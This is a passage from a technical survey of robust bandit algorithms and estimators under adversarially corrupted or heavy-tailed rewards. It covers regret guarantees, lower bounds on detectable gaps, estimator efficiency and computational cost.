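In the Bernoulli test, ρ was 0, 3% or 5%. Basu and colleagues report that all the algorithms had logarithmic regret on clean data. With corruption, HuberUCB and SeqHuberUCB still had logarithmic regret after a short linear phase of forced exploration, but the other three had linear regret. Basu and colleagues describe the results for Student and Pareto rewards as similar. SeqHuberUCB stayed close to HuberUCB except on Pareto rewards with heavy corruption.

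All the thresholds are below the 4σ the theory requires, and Basu and colleagues say that 0.1σ seemed to work better in the Bernoulli case. A small β makes sense for symmetric rewards. At ρ = 5%, false rewards can shift the estimate for normal rewards by 0.21σ if β = 4σ but only by 0.08σ if β = σ, which is close to the median's 0.07σ. But the regret theorem doesn't apply when β is below 4σ. In the Bernoulli test, no clean reward lies within 0.05σ of its arm's mean, so w is 0 and the bonus formula breaks down.

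The Bernoulli result is hard to explain from these settings. Every observed reward is 0 or 1, so the share of ones is all an algorithm can learn about an arm. At ρ = 3% that share is 97.1% for the middle arm and 96.0% for the best one, so any estimator would rank the middle arm higher. Knowing the variances doesn't help, because the middle arm has the larger variance and so gets a larger bonus.

Something similar should happen in the Student test. With β = σ, the estimates of the two best arms swap order once ρ exceeds about 1.2%. HuberUCB would then lose 0.05 per round. This is small compared with the 0.9 lost on each pull of the worst arm, so its regret can look flat next to the other algorithms' curves.

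The Pareto test has a wider gap, and the estimates keep the right order even at ρ = 5%, at about 0.45 for the best arm and 0.30 for the next. HuberUCB also benefited in this test from its allowance for bias, σ²/β, which adds 0.83 to the best arm's index and only 0.11 to the next arm's because the best arm has by far the largest variance. A test in which the best arm has the smallest variance would be more demanding.

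A separate test without corruption supports the larger threshold. The three arms had skewed Weibull rewards, and the arm with the highest mean, 0.95, had a median of 0.49, lower than the second arm's 0.58. Basu and colleagues found that β values around 4σ worked best in this test.

### Corrupted and heavy-tailed linear contextual bandits

Huber's loss also works in linear contextual bandits, where the algorithm has to learn the coefficients of an action's d features. Tani and Futami study this setting in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*. The reward noise needs only a finite moment of some order p between 1 and 2, so its variance may be infinite. The adversary has a corruption budget C, but a single change may be of any size.

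The algorithm, CR-Hvt-UCB, divides each prediction error by a scale before applying the Huber loss. The scale is at least as large as the known limit on that round's noise, and it rises with √C and with the algorithm's uncertainty about the chosen action, so a reward has less influence on the coefficients in rounds where a false one could do the most harm. Weighting by noise alone would be risky because a low-noise reward can also be false, as *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) points out.

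After each reward, CR-Hvt-UCB moves the coefficients one step in the direction that reduces the Huber loss of that reward, then brings them back into the permitted range if necessary. This step is an instance of online mirror descent, and the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of rounds. GAdaOFUL (Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier algorithm for corruption and finite-variance noise, instead solves an optimisation problem over all past rewards in every round.

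If ν_t limits the size of the noise in round t, so that E[|noise|^p] ≤ ν_t^p, the regret is of order

d·T^((2−p)/(2p))·(√(Σ_t ν_t²) + max(1, C)),

up to logarithmic factors. For a finite variance, p is 2 and the power of T disappears. The corruption term is then of order dC, which is the best possible for linear bandits. Heavier tails make corruption more costly. At p = 1.5, the extra factor is T^(1/6), or 10 for a million rounds.

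Tani and Futami say the algorithm needs no prior knowledge of C or the noise bounds. In the corollaries for this case, however, the designer must still supply upper bounds on both, and the regret depends on those upper bounds instead of the true values. An upper bound on C of order √T doesn't change the order of the regret.

Like the other guarantees based on a budget, this one is useless at a constant attack rate. No algorithm for contextual bandits can avoid regret of order ρ²σ²T there, according to *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020). The Huber loss probably limits the harm from a single huge false reward, but the reward's full size still counts toward the theorem's budget.

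Tani and Futami compared CR-Hvt-UCB with GAdaOFUL on simulated problems with ten features, 20 random actions per round and 5,000 rounds, averaging over ten runs. The adversary reversed the sign of the expected reward until its changes added up to 100. With Student noise, which has a finite variance, the two algorithms had similar regret, but CR-Hvt-UCB ran several orders of magnitude faster. With Pareto noise of infinite variance, GAdaOFUL's regret grew almost linearly even without corruption. CR-Hvt-UCB's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, although corruption raised it. Reversing a sign changed a reward by at most 2, so the extreme rewards came only from the noise.

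## How the attack rate limits every estimator

When a constant share of the rewards is false, the median, the trimmed mean and Huber's estimator all have an error that more data cannot remove. A better estimator could reduce this error but not eliminate it, because two arms with different clean rewards can produce the same distribution of observed rewards.

### Two arms that look the same

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 5/9 and another with probability 4/9, both give 0 otherwise, and the attack rate ρ is 10%. The adversary changes each reward it corrupts to 0 on the better arm and to 1 on the worse arm. Both arms then show a 1 with probability 0.5, since 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5 and 0.9 × 4/9 + 0.1 = 0.5. Any estimator that uses only the observed rewards must in the long run give both arms the same value, so it is wrong by at least 1/18 on at least one of the two means.

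Swapping the two arms leaves the observed rewards unchanged, so a bandit algorithm behaves the same way in both versions of the problem. In at least one version, it pulls the worse arm at least half the time on average and loses at least 1/18 of a unit of reward per round, or about 5,600 units over 100,000 rounds. Regret therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds, whatever the algorithm does.

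For rewards of 0 or 1, an adversary of this kind can hide any gap up to ρ/(1 − ρ). At an attack rate of 2.9%, it can make the two adverts with click rates of 2% and 5% both show a click rate of 4.85%, so they become indistinguishable.

An adversary that sees the clean rewards before deciding which ones to replace can do more damage. Niss and Tewari give the example of two arms with success probabilities p and p − ρ. The adversary changes only 0s to 1s on the worse arm, which raises that arm's observed success rate by the full ρ and makes it match the better arm. If the adversary also changes 1s to 0s on the better arm, it can hide a gap of 2ρ.

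The false rewards in these examples are not outliers, and continuous rewards can also be corrupted without outliers. Altschuler and colleagues use an arm whose clean rewards are spread evenly between −1 and 1. At ρ = 10%, the adversary places its false rewards just outside that range, so that the observed rewards are spread evenly between −1.11 and 1.11. An arm with a clean mean of 0.11 or −0.11 can produce exactly the same distribution, with false rewards at most 0.22 beyond its clean range, so a filter for extreme values would remove nothing.

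These are worst cases. If every arm receives false rewards from the same distribution, the medians keep their order however close the arms are.

### The smallest gap that anyone can detect

For normal rewards with equal standard deviations, Agrawal and colleagues worked out exactly which gaps between two arms' means an adversary can hide. Their condition uses the curve formed by taking the higher of the two arms' bell curves at each point. If the area under this curve, multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the attack rate, is at most 1, the adversary can make both arms produce the same observed distribution. It does this by adding false rewards above the midpoint between the means to the worse arm, and below the midpoint to the better arm.

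For σ = 1 the area reaches exactly 1 at a gap of

2Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ρ))),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. This is twice the largest shift that the same corruption can cause in a median, since the adversary can push the two medians towards each other. The median is the best possible estimator in this respect: for any symmetric distribution with a single peak, no estimator that moves along with the data when all rewards shift by a constant has a smaller worst-case error.

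The minimum gap depends on what the adversary can see and what the designer knows about the clean rewards. The table gives this gap in standard deviations.

| Attack rate ρ | Normal rewards, corruption ignores their values | Normal rewards, adversary chooses which to corrupt | Only the variance is known (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
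| 20% | 0.64 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 30% | 1.13 | 1.68 | 1.73 |

The second column uses 2Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ρ), because this adversary can remove low rewards from one arm and high rewards from the other.

The last column comes from an example with ρ = 1%. One arm gives +10σ in about 1% of pulls, another gives −10σ equally often, and both otherwise give 0, so their means are 0.2σ apart. The adversary adds −10σ to the first arm's rewards and +10σ to the second's, each in 1% of pulls. Both arms then have the same reward distribution, with 0 in 98% of pulls and each extreme in 1%. If the rewards were known to be normal, this attack would be obvious, so the values in the normal columns are much smaller at low attack rates.

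Below the minimum gap, no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret against the worst-case adversary, but the loss per round is small. With normal rewards and ρ = 5%, an algorithm that follows the medians can settle on the wrong arm only if that arm is within 0.13σ of the best, so its long-run loss is at most 0.13σ per round, whereas an algorithm that follows the sample means has no such limit.

### How many pulls the remaining gaps take

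On clean data, the Lai–Robbins bound requires about ln T / D pulls of an inferior arm. Agrawal and colleagues proved a similar bound for corrupted rewards, replacing D with D_ρ, the smaller divergence that CRIMED uses. D_ρ compares the inferior arm with an alternative distribution whose mean is at least as high as the best arm's, after an adversary has corrupted a share ρ of both to make their observed distributions as similar as possible.

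The proof compares the real problem with a hypothetical one in which the inferior arm is the best. An algorithm that does well on both must behave differently in each, and it can only tell them apart by pulling that arm. Each pull contributes D_ρ of evidence on average and the algorithm needs about ln T in total, so it must pull the arm at least about ln T / D_ρ times. If the arm's observed rewards have the same distribution in both problems, D_ρ is zero and the algorithm can't tell the problems apart however often it pulls the arm.

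The adversary does the most damage by placing its false rewards where clean rewards would best distinguish the arms. This caps the factor by which any single reward can favor one arm over the other. For normal rewards with a gap of 1σ and ρ = 5%, the cap is about 2.6 to 1. On clean data, a reward 3σ above the midpoint between the arms would favor the better one by 20 to 1.

The next table shows how this changes the minimum number of pulls of an inferior arm in 100,000 rounds, again for normal rewards and ρ = 5%. The values include only the leading term, which becomes exact as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

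| Gap | Clean rewards | 5% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 368 | 2,600 |
| 0.5σ | 92 | 250 |
| 1σ | 23 | 45 |
| 2σ | 6 | 11 |
| 10σ | less than 1 | 4 |

Corruption hurts performance most when the gap between arms is just above the minimum. It also matters for very large gaps, because D_ρ cannot exceed the ceiling given earlier, 2.65 at ρ = 5%. However far apart the arms are, the algorithm has to pull the worse arm about four times to rule out that its low rewards were corrupted.

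CRIMED attains this bound in the limit for every gap above the minimum. When Agrawal and colleagues published CRIMED, no other algorithm for unlimited corruption had as sharp a guarantee.

Basu and colleagues had earlier derived a lower bound from arms with only two possible rewards. Their adversary pulls the two observed means together, leaving a *corrupted gap* of

Δ(1 − ρ) − 2ρσ.

The first part of the corrupted gap shrinks because a share ρ of the clean rewards is missing, and the second part is the shift caused by the false rewards. In the example with probabilities 5/9 and 4/9, the corrupted gap is less than 0.001, as expected for arms that look the same. At ρ = 5%, a gap of 1σ shrinks to 0.85σ, but a gap of 0.25σ shrinks to 0.14σ. The required number of pulls grows roughly as ln T divided by the square of the corrupted gap, so the arm with the 0.25σ gap needs over three times as many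 pulls as it would on clean data.

Their bound has three ranges of gap size. Corruption can erase gaps up to 2ρσ/√(1 − 2ρ), which is 0.105σ at ρ = 5%. For gaps between that value and 2σ, the difficulty depends on the corrupted gap. For gaps above 2σ, it depends only on the attack rate, and the limit is the same (1 − 2ρ)·ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) as for normal rewards.

The permanent error also rules out some methods of finding the best arm. On clean data, several fast methods can safely discard the best arm as long as a nearly equal one remains, because the small losses from each round add up to a small total. With false rewards, each comparison also carries the unavoidable errors of both arms, and these accumulate over the rounds. Altschuler and colleagues could adapt successive elimination to corrupted rewards, but not three faster methods that rely on keeping a nearly equal arm.

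### What the algorithms guarantee at an attack rate of 5%

The table compares the robust algorithms by the smallest gap for which their theorems guarantee logarithmic regret when ρ = 5% and T = 100,000. The last column shows the largest gap that false rewards can actually reverse in the long run if the clean rewards are normal and the corruption doesn't depend on their values.

| Algorithm | Clean rewards assumed | Smallest gap covered | Largest gap the estimates can reverse |
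|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMED | normal, known variance | 0.13σ | 0.13σ |
| med-E-UCB, general theorem | enough density near the median | 0.25σ (normal rewards) | 0.13σ |
| med-E-UCB, ready-made version | normal | 0.50σ | 0.13σ |
| HuberUCB, simplified version | symmetric, known variance | 2.3σ | 0.42σ |
| crUCB with trimmed mean | sub-Gaussian | 8.3σ | 0.23σ |

The entries follow from the conditions in the theorems. The general theorem of Guan and colleagues requires the best arm's 45% quantile to lie above the other arm's 55% quantile, which for normal rewards takes a gap of 2 × 0.126σ. The version they state for normal rewards requires twice that gap. The simplified result for HuberUCB requires Δ(w − ρ) > 32ρσ. With w = 3/4, the minimum when the variance is known, the gap must exceed 1.6σ/0.7 ≈ 2.3σ, compared with the 1.8σ found earlier for normal rewards. With α = ρ, the condition for crUCB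 reduces to Δ ≥ σ√(6 ln T).

Replacing the trimmed mean with the shorth mean in crUCB raises the algorithm's threshold from 8.3σ to 18.7σ. Both thresholds increase with the length of the run, and the trimmed mean's reaches 11σ at a billion rounds.

The theorems assume different things about the clean rewards and the adversary, so this is not a ranking of how well the algorithms work. The crUCB theorem allows an adversary who knows every reward in advance and picks which ones to corrupt, while CRIMED's adversary corrupts rewards at random. The general theorem for med-E-UCB has the threshold listed for the stronger adversary in the table of minimum gaps, because its error bound is about twice as wide as random corruption requires.

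Much of the difference also comes from loose proofs. The lower bound of Basu and colleagues subtracts 2ρσ from the gap, while the guarantee for HuberUCB subtracts 32ρσ. The crUCB threshold is high because its proof allows for extreme clean rewards that trimming removes. In simulations, crUCB did well with a gap of only about one standard deviation.

The small entries need as much caution as the large ones, because they describe the limit of very long runs. For a finite run, Agrawal and colleagues bound CRIMED's pulls of an inferior arm by ln T divided by D_ρ minus a correction, plus lower-order terms. The correction is

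2δ(Δ + δ + minimum gap), with δ² = 1/ln(1 + ln(1 + ln T)),

in units of σ = 1. At T = 100,000, δ is 0.89 and the correction is larger than D_ρ at every gap, so the bound gives no number at all. For a gap of 1σ, the correction becomes small enough only when ln ln ln T is about 93, which no real run will ever reach. CRIMED did well in runs of 10,000 rounds, but for runs of that length the evidence is experimental.

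The theorem for med-E-UCB has a similar problem. It requires a number of forced pulls proportional to 1/(s − ρ)², and the assumed share s must be close to ρ when the gap is small. With two arms and a gap of 0.36σ, the forced pulls alone would take up all 100,000 rounds.

### Why the data cannot reveal the attack rate

Agrawal and colleagues proved that nobody can build a valid confidence interval without an upper limit on ρ, answering a question Wang and Ramdas had asked.

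The argument starts from the case ρ = 1/2. If half of an arm's rewards lie near 0 and half near 10, its clean mean may be 0, with false rewards near 10, or 10, with false rewards near 0. The same ambiguity can arise between any two distributions, so D_ρ is zero for every pair of arms.

A valid upper limit on an arm's mean can be used to test whether the mean lies below a threshold, by collecting rewards until the limit falls below that threshold. Any such test with error probability δ needs at least ln(1/δ) / D_ρ rewards on average. If the designer knows nothing about ρ, the test must be valid at every rate up to one half, where D_ρ falls to zero and the number of rewards needed becomes infinite. For the same reason, logarithmic regret is impossible without a limit on ρ strictly below one half.

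Assuming a very high limit on the attack rate, to be cautious, doesn't help much. At a limit of 28%, two normal arms one standard deviation apart are already indistinguishable. At 49%, the smallest gap at which two arms can be told apart is 4.1σ. The designer therefore has to base a realistic limit on information other than the reward data, such as the known failure rate of a sensor.

But in the simulations of Niss and Tewari, a wrong guess about the attack rate did little harm to crUCB. The two results are compatible for two reasons.

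A bandit algorithm only has to rank the arms, which is easier than giving a valid interval for each. Suppose two arms with normal rewards have a gap of 1σ, and the designer assumes an attack rate of ρ = 1% when the true rate is 5%. False rewards can shift each median by up to 0.066σ, but the designer allows for only 0.013σ. After 10,000 pulls, the resulting 95% interval extends about 0.04σ to either side of the median, so in the worst case it nearly always misses the clean mean. The algorithm can still rank the arms correctly, because the medians remain at least 0.87σ apart.

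The simulated problem was also too easy for the choice of α to matter much, because the plain average would nearly have been enough. The means were 9 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the false ratings stayed on that scale, the worst possible corruption at ρ = 5% would have moved the sample means to 8.55 and 8.10, which is still the right order. Without trimming, the order could reverse only at an attack rate above 9%. At 10%, the other rate tested, the worst case would only just reverse it, and the false ratings came at random from a range instead of sitting at the extremes.

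The impossibility result covers every distribution and every adversary, including adversaries whose corruption is hardest to detect. A designer who sees low regret in a simulation can check it against the true means, which are unknown when the algorithm runs on real rewards.

### When the true rate exceeds the assumed one

Some estimators get gradually worse as the attack rate rises above the rate they were set for, and others fail abruptly. The table shows the long-run error, in standard deviations, of six estimators set for an attack rate of 5%. The clean rewards are normally distributed, and every false reward lies 1,000 standard deviations above their mean.

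| Estimator | True rate 4% | True rate 10% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Catoni's estimator with bounded ψ | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Huber's estimator, β = 4σ | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, α = 5% | 0.08 | 56 | 167 |
| Shorth mean, α = 5% | 0 | 105 | 211 |
| Median of means, blocks of eight | 0.18 | 125 | 126 |

The first three limit the influence of any one reward, so each additional false reward adds a little to the error. The median and Huber's estimator with a fixed threshold don't use ρ, and their errors stay bounded until nearly half of the rewards are false.

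The trimmed mean and the shorth mean fail once one side has more false rewards than the estimator discards there. At a true attack rate of 6%, the trimmed mean is already off by 11σ. The shorth mean does worse because its interval must stretch to the false rewards to include enough values, and it then includes all of them and drops the lowest genuine ones.

Median of means with blocks of eight rewards fails at a true corruption rate of 8.3% if the corruption is random. An adversary who can choose where to place false rewards needs to corrupt only 6.25% of them, by placing one in each of half the blocks.

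Discarding too much is therefore safer than discarding too little. For normal rewards and a true attack rate of 5%, raising α from 5% to 20% lowers the trimmed mean's largest possible shift from 0.11σ to 0.08σ. For skewed rewards, the same change adds bias, as it did for headline A's reading times.

An algorithm can also use the assumed rate outside its estimator. In med-E-UCB, the amount of forced exploration, set by b, depends on the margin between the assumed rate s and the true rate ρ. With s = 10%, the theorem requires b = 800 if the true rate is 5%, 5,000 if it is 8%, and 2 million if it is 9.9%. If the true rate is 10%, no value of b is enough, though a larger s restores the guarantee if the arms are far enough apart. The good results with b = 4 suggest that the algorithm may still work far outside the theorem's conditions.

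CRIMED uses the assumed attack rate to set both the number of forced pulls and its allowance for corrupted medians. If the designer assumes 1%, each arm gets 139 forced pulls in a run of 100,000 rounds. After those pulls, the chance that false rewards make up most of an arm's data is below one in ten billion, even if the true rate is 20%. But at 20%, false rewards could move two medians 0.64σ closer together, while CRIMED allows for only 0.025σ. It therefore treats a small difference between the medians as stronger evidence than it is, and pulls the arm that seems worse less often than it should.

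## What robust estimators cost when rewards are clean

A robust estimator discards or shrinks some rewards, which wastes information when none of them are false. The bandit algorithm then needs extra pulls of the worse arms to make up for the loss. Robust estimators can also require forced pulls, more knowledge from the designer, and more memory and computing time.

### Statistical efficiency

Statisticians measure the wasted information by comparing variances in large samples. The variance of an estimate from n rewards is usually about V/n, where the constant V depends on the estimator and the distribution of the rewards. The *efficiency* of estimator A relative to estimator B is B's V divided by A's. If that efficiency is 50%, A needs twice as many rewards as B to be equally precise.

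For normal rewards, the sample mean has V = σ², and no unbiased estimator does better. The median has V = (π/2)σ², as the lecture notes *Efficiency of Robust Estimators* explain. Its efficiency is therefore 2/π, or about 64%, so it needs about 57% more rewards to match the mean's precision. The loss is smaller with few rewards. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) puts the median's efficiency at 72% for ten rewards and 66% for 15. With one or two rewards, the median equals the mean.

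Estimators between the mean and the median lose much less efficiency. Trimming 10% at each end gives an efficiency of 94%, according to *Notes on robust statistics* (2025), from the Czech Technical University. Huber's estimator reaches 95% at his recommended threshold, β = 1.345σ. Efficiency falls with heavier trimming or a lower threshold. The trimmed mean drops to 87% at α = 20%, and Huber's estimator drops to 67% at β = 0.1σ, the threshold Basu and colleagues used in their Bernoulli test. At β = 4σ, the loss for Huber's estimator is negligible.

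The Czech notes also recommend the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which averages every pair of values and takes the median of those averages. Its efficiency is 95.5%, and it breaks down only when 29% of the values are false, the point at which half of all pairs contain at least one false value. None of the bandit algorithms described so far uses it, perhaps partly because 10,000 rewards form about 50 million pairs to average.

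The sample mean can be less efficient than the median when clean rewards have heavier tails than a normal distribution. For the Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of the center, the median is twice as efficient as the mean. For Student's t, the median is more efficient below about 4.68 degrees of freedom, according to the blog post *Example of efficiency for mean vs. median* (2009). With 3 degrees of freedom, as in one of the tests by Basu and colleagues, it is 1.6 times as efficient.

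Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, argued that such tails are common even in good data. In one analysis of nine long series of careful measurements, the errors resembled Student's t with 5 to 9 degrees of freedom, for which the sample mean is only 80% to 93% as efficient as the best possible estimator. Hampel also cites a calculation by John Tukey in which up to 10% of the values come from a normal distribution three times as wide as the rest. At 10%, the mean's efficiency is about 70%, worse than the median's, while a 6% trimmed mean stays above about 95% from 0% to 10%.

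These comparisons all use symmetric distributions, so they leave out the lasting bias that robust estimators can have when rewards are skewed. Hampel considered robust methods unsuitable for estimating an average income, because the few very large incomes matter. The advice for such cases was to study the tails carefully and "otherwise hope and pray".

### From variance to regret

UCB stops pulling an inferior arm once the bonus is small compared with the gap Δ. The bonus has to be proportional to √(V ln t / n) to cover the estimate's random error, so shrinking it to a given fraction of the gap takes a number of pulls proportional to V ln T / Δ². Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm's total regret is proportional to V ln T / Δ.

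On clean rewards, an estimator with efficiency e multiplies the regret by 1/e. With normal rewards, this factor is about 1.57 for the median, 1.06 for the 10% trimmed mean and 1.05 for Huber's estimator with β = 1.345σ.

Suppose an arm with normal rewards has a gap of 0.25σ in a run of 100,000 rounds. The Lai–Robbins minimum is 368 pulls. Multiplying by these factors gives 579 pulls for the median, 391 for the trimmed mean and 388 for Huber's estimator. The median's 211 extra pulls lose about 53σ of reward. If an outlier at the start makes the algorithm stop pulling the best arm, the same run loses nearly 25,000σ.

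Guan and colleagues require ω ≥ 2/l² for the median's bonus. A normal distribution with σ = 1 has a density l of 0.399 at its center, so ω must be at least 12.6. The sample mean needs 8 for the same error probability, so the ratio is again π/2.

The factor of 1.57 applies to small gaps. It rises to about 1.7 at a gap of 3σ, because only half of the rewards have to be far off for the median to miss by a large amount, and this is more likely than the normal approximation suggests. An arm with a gap that large needs only a few pulls anyway.

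The bonus in a UCB algorithm has to match the estimator. Combining the median with the narrowest possible bonus creates the kind of mismatch Fan and Glynn studied, in which regret can grow as a power of T. The standard bonus, 2σ√(2 ln t / n), is wide enough for the median, because its square is four times that of the narrowest one and the median needs only 1.57 times. Replacing the mean with the median under the standard bonus changes the leading term of the regret very little, since the algorithm was already exploring more than necessary.

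In very long runs, another algorithm, CRIMED, can avoid the extra regret. It also ranks arms by their medians, but its regret asymptotically matches the lower bound of Agrawal and colleagues, which approaches the Lai–Robbins minimum as ρ shrinks.

### Loose constants in the proofs

Regret bounds for robust algorithms often suggest a much larger increase in pulls than the estimators' variance does. The bound for median of means allows 48 times as many pulls as the one for Catoni's estimator. With normal rewards and many blocks, however, median of means has the same efficiency as the median, so with a well-chosen bonus it would need only about 1.57 times as many pulls as the sample mean.

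The bonus in crUCB contains the factor 1/(1 − 2α). At α = 10%, this factor multiplies the number of pulls by 1.56, although the trimmed mean's variance is only 6% higher than the sample mean's. For HuberUCB with ρ set to 0, normal rewards, a gap of σ and a million rounds, the theorem of Basu and colleagues bounds the pulls of an inferior arm at about 465, compared with the Lai–Robbins minimum of 28.

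Published simulations on clean rewards fit the smaller estimates. Niss and Tewari found that assuming a little corruption when there was none barely raised crUCB's regret, and every algorithm Basu and colleagues tested had logarithmic regret without corruption.

### Forced pulls

UCB with the sample mean needs to pull each arm only once before it starts choosing arms by their upper confidence bounds. By round 1 million, the version with Catoni's estimator must have pulled each arm 111 times, HuberUCB about 61 times even with ρ = 0, and med-E-UCB 56 times with the settings from its simulations. Basu and colleagues note that some forced exploration is unavoidable when the designer knows only that the variance is finite.

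Forced pulls add no regret if UCB would have made them anyway. At a gap of 0.25σ, an inferior arm needs at least 442 pulls in a million rounds, far more than any of these algorithms forces. At a gap of 2σ it needs only seven, so nearly all the forced pulls are wasted.

The ten-arm simulation of Guan and colleagues is an extreme case, because its gaps range from 2σ to 18σ. On clean data, the minimum loss is about 100 if each arm is pulled at least once, while med-E-UCB lost 4,200 through forced pulls. When the gaps are large, forced pulls can therefore add far more loss than the median's higher variance does.

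In epsilon-greedy, the exploration constant c has to grow in proportion to V to keep the chance of misranking two arms the same. At the smallest safe c, the median therefore again has about 1.57 times the regret of the mean.

### What the designer has to know

Even ordinary UCB needs an upper bound on σ, and a loose bound can add more pulls than a robust estimator does. The number of pulls grows with the square of the assumed σ, so a bound 25% too high adds about as many pulls as switching from the mean to the median, and a bound twice the true value quadruples the pulls. This explains why crUCB's regret depended more on σ₀ than on α in Niss and Tewari's simulations.

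Estimating σ robustly also takes more rewards. The median absolute deviation, which Basu and colleagues suggest, tolerates almost half of the values being false. But for normal data, *Notes on robust statistics* puts its efficiency at only 37% of the standard deviation's, so it needs about 2.7 times as many rewards for the same precision. The notes also describe Qn, a scale estimator based on the distances between pairs of values, which tolerates as many false values and has an efficiency of 82%.

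With robust estimators, the user also needs to know the attack rate. Guessing too high lowers the trimmed mean's efficiency only modestly, from 97% to 87% when α rises from 5% to 20%. The same change in crUCB multiplies the pulls by 2.25, because the algorithm widens its bonus much more than the variance requires.

### Memory and time

The sample mean requires storing only two numbers per arm, but the median requires storing all of the arm's rewards, because any of them may later become the middle value. A standard method keeps the lower half of the rewards in one heap and the upper half in another, which gives quick access to the largest value of the lower half and the smallest of the upper half. Adding a reward then takes time of order ln n.

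The trimmed mean requires the rewards in sorted order. Re-sorting n rewards after every pull takes time of order n ln n, but a search tree that also stores the sum of each branch reduces this to order ln n. Huber's estimator normally requires several passes through all the rewards, but SeqHuberUCB avoids these passes for most pulls.

Catoni's estimator takes the most computation. Its scale β depends on the failure probability, which Robust UCB lowers in every round. Each arm's estimate therefore changes every round, even if the algorithm didn't pull that arm, so the algorithm has to solve one equation per arm each time.

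*Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* (2026), which studies players who choose an arm jointly, uses a truncated mean whose cut-offs depend on the length of the run instead of the current round. The algorithm therefore never has to reconsider a reward and can store only a sum and a count.

Bubeck and colleagues asked in 2012 whether any estimator could match the accuracy of median of means with constant time and memory per pull. But many applications have enough memory to store every reward, since a million rewards take up only about eight megabytes. If rewards can take only a few values, such as ratings from 0 to 10, the algorithm can store a count for each value instead of the full list. This works for all the estimators in the table below.

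### The estimators side by side

The table's error column assumes normally distributed clean rewards and corruption that doesn't depend on their values. When 5% of rewards are corrupted, Huber's estimator with β = 1.345σ can be off by 0.09σ in the long run, and the median by 0.07σ. So Huber's estimator protects nearly as well as the median and loses much less precision on clean data. But HuberUCB's guarantee doesn't cover a threshold as low as 1.345σ.

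| Estimator | Efficiency on normal rewards | Breakdown point | Long-run error with 5% false rewards | What UCB needs to know | Memory and time per pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 100% | 1/n | no limit | σ | two numbers, constant time |
| Median | 64% | 1/2 | up to 0.07σ | density near the median, limit on ρ | all rewards, time of order ln n |
| Trimmed mean, α = 10% | 94% | 10% | up to 0.09σ | σ, limit on ρ | all rewards, time of order ln n with a search tree |
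| Catoni's estimator | near 100% in large samples | 1/n | grows with n towards the sample mean's error | limit on the variance | all rewards, one equation per arm in every round |
| Huber's estimator, β = 1.345σ | 95% | 1/2 | up to 0.09σ | σ, ρ, and a limit on the bias if rewards are skewed | all rewards, several passes through them (rarely needed in SeqHuberUCB) |
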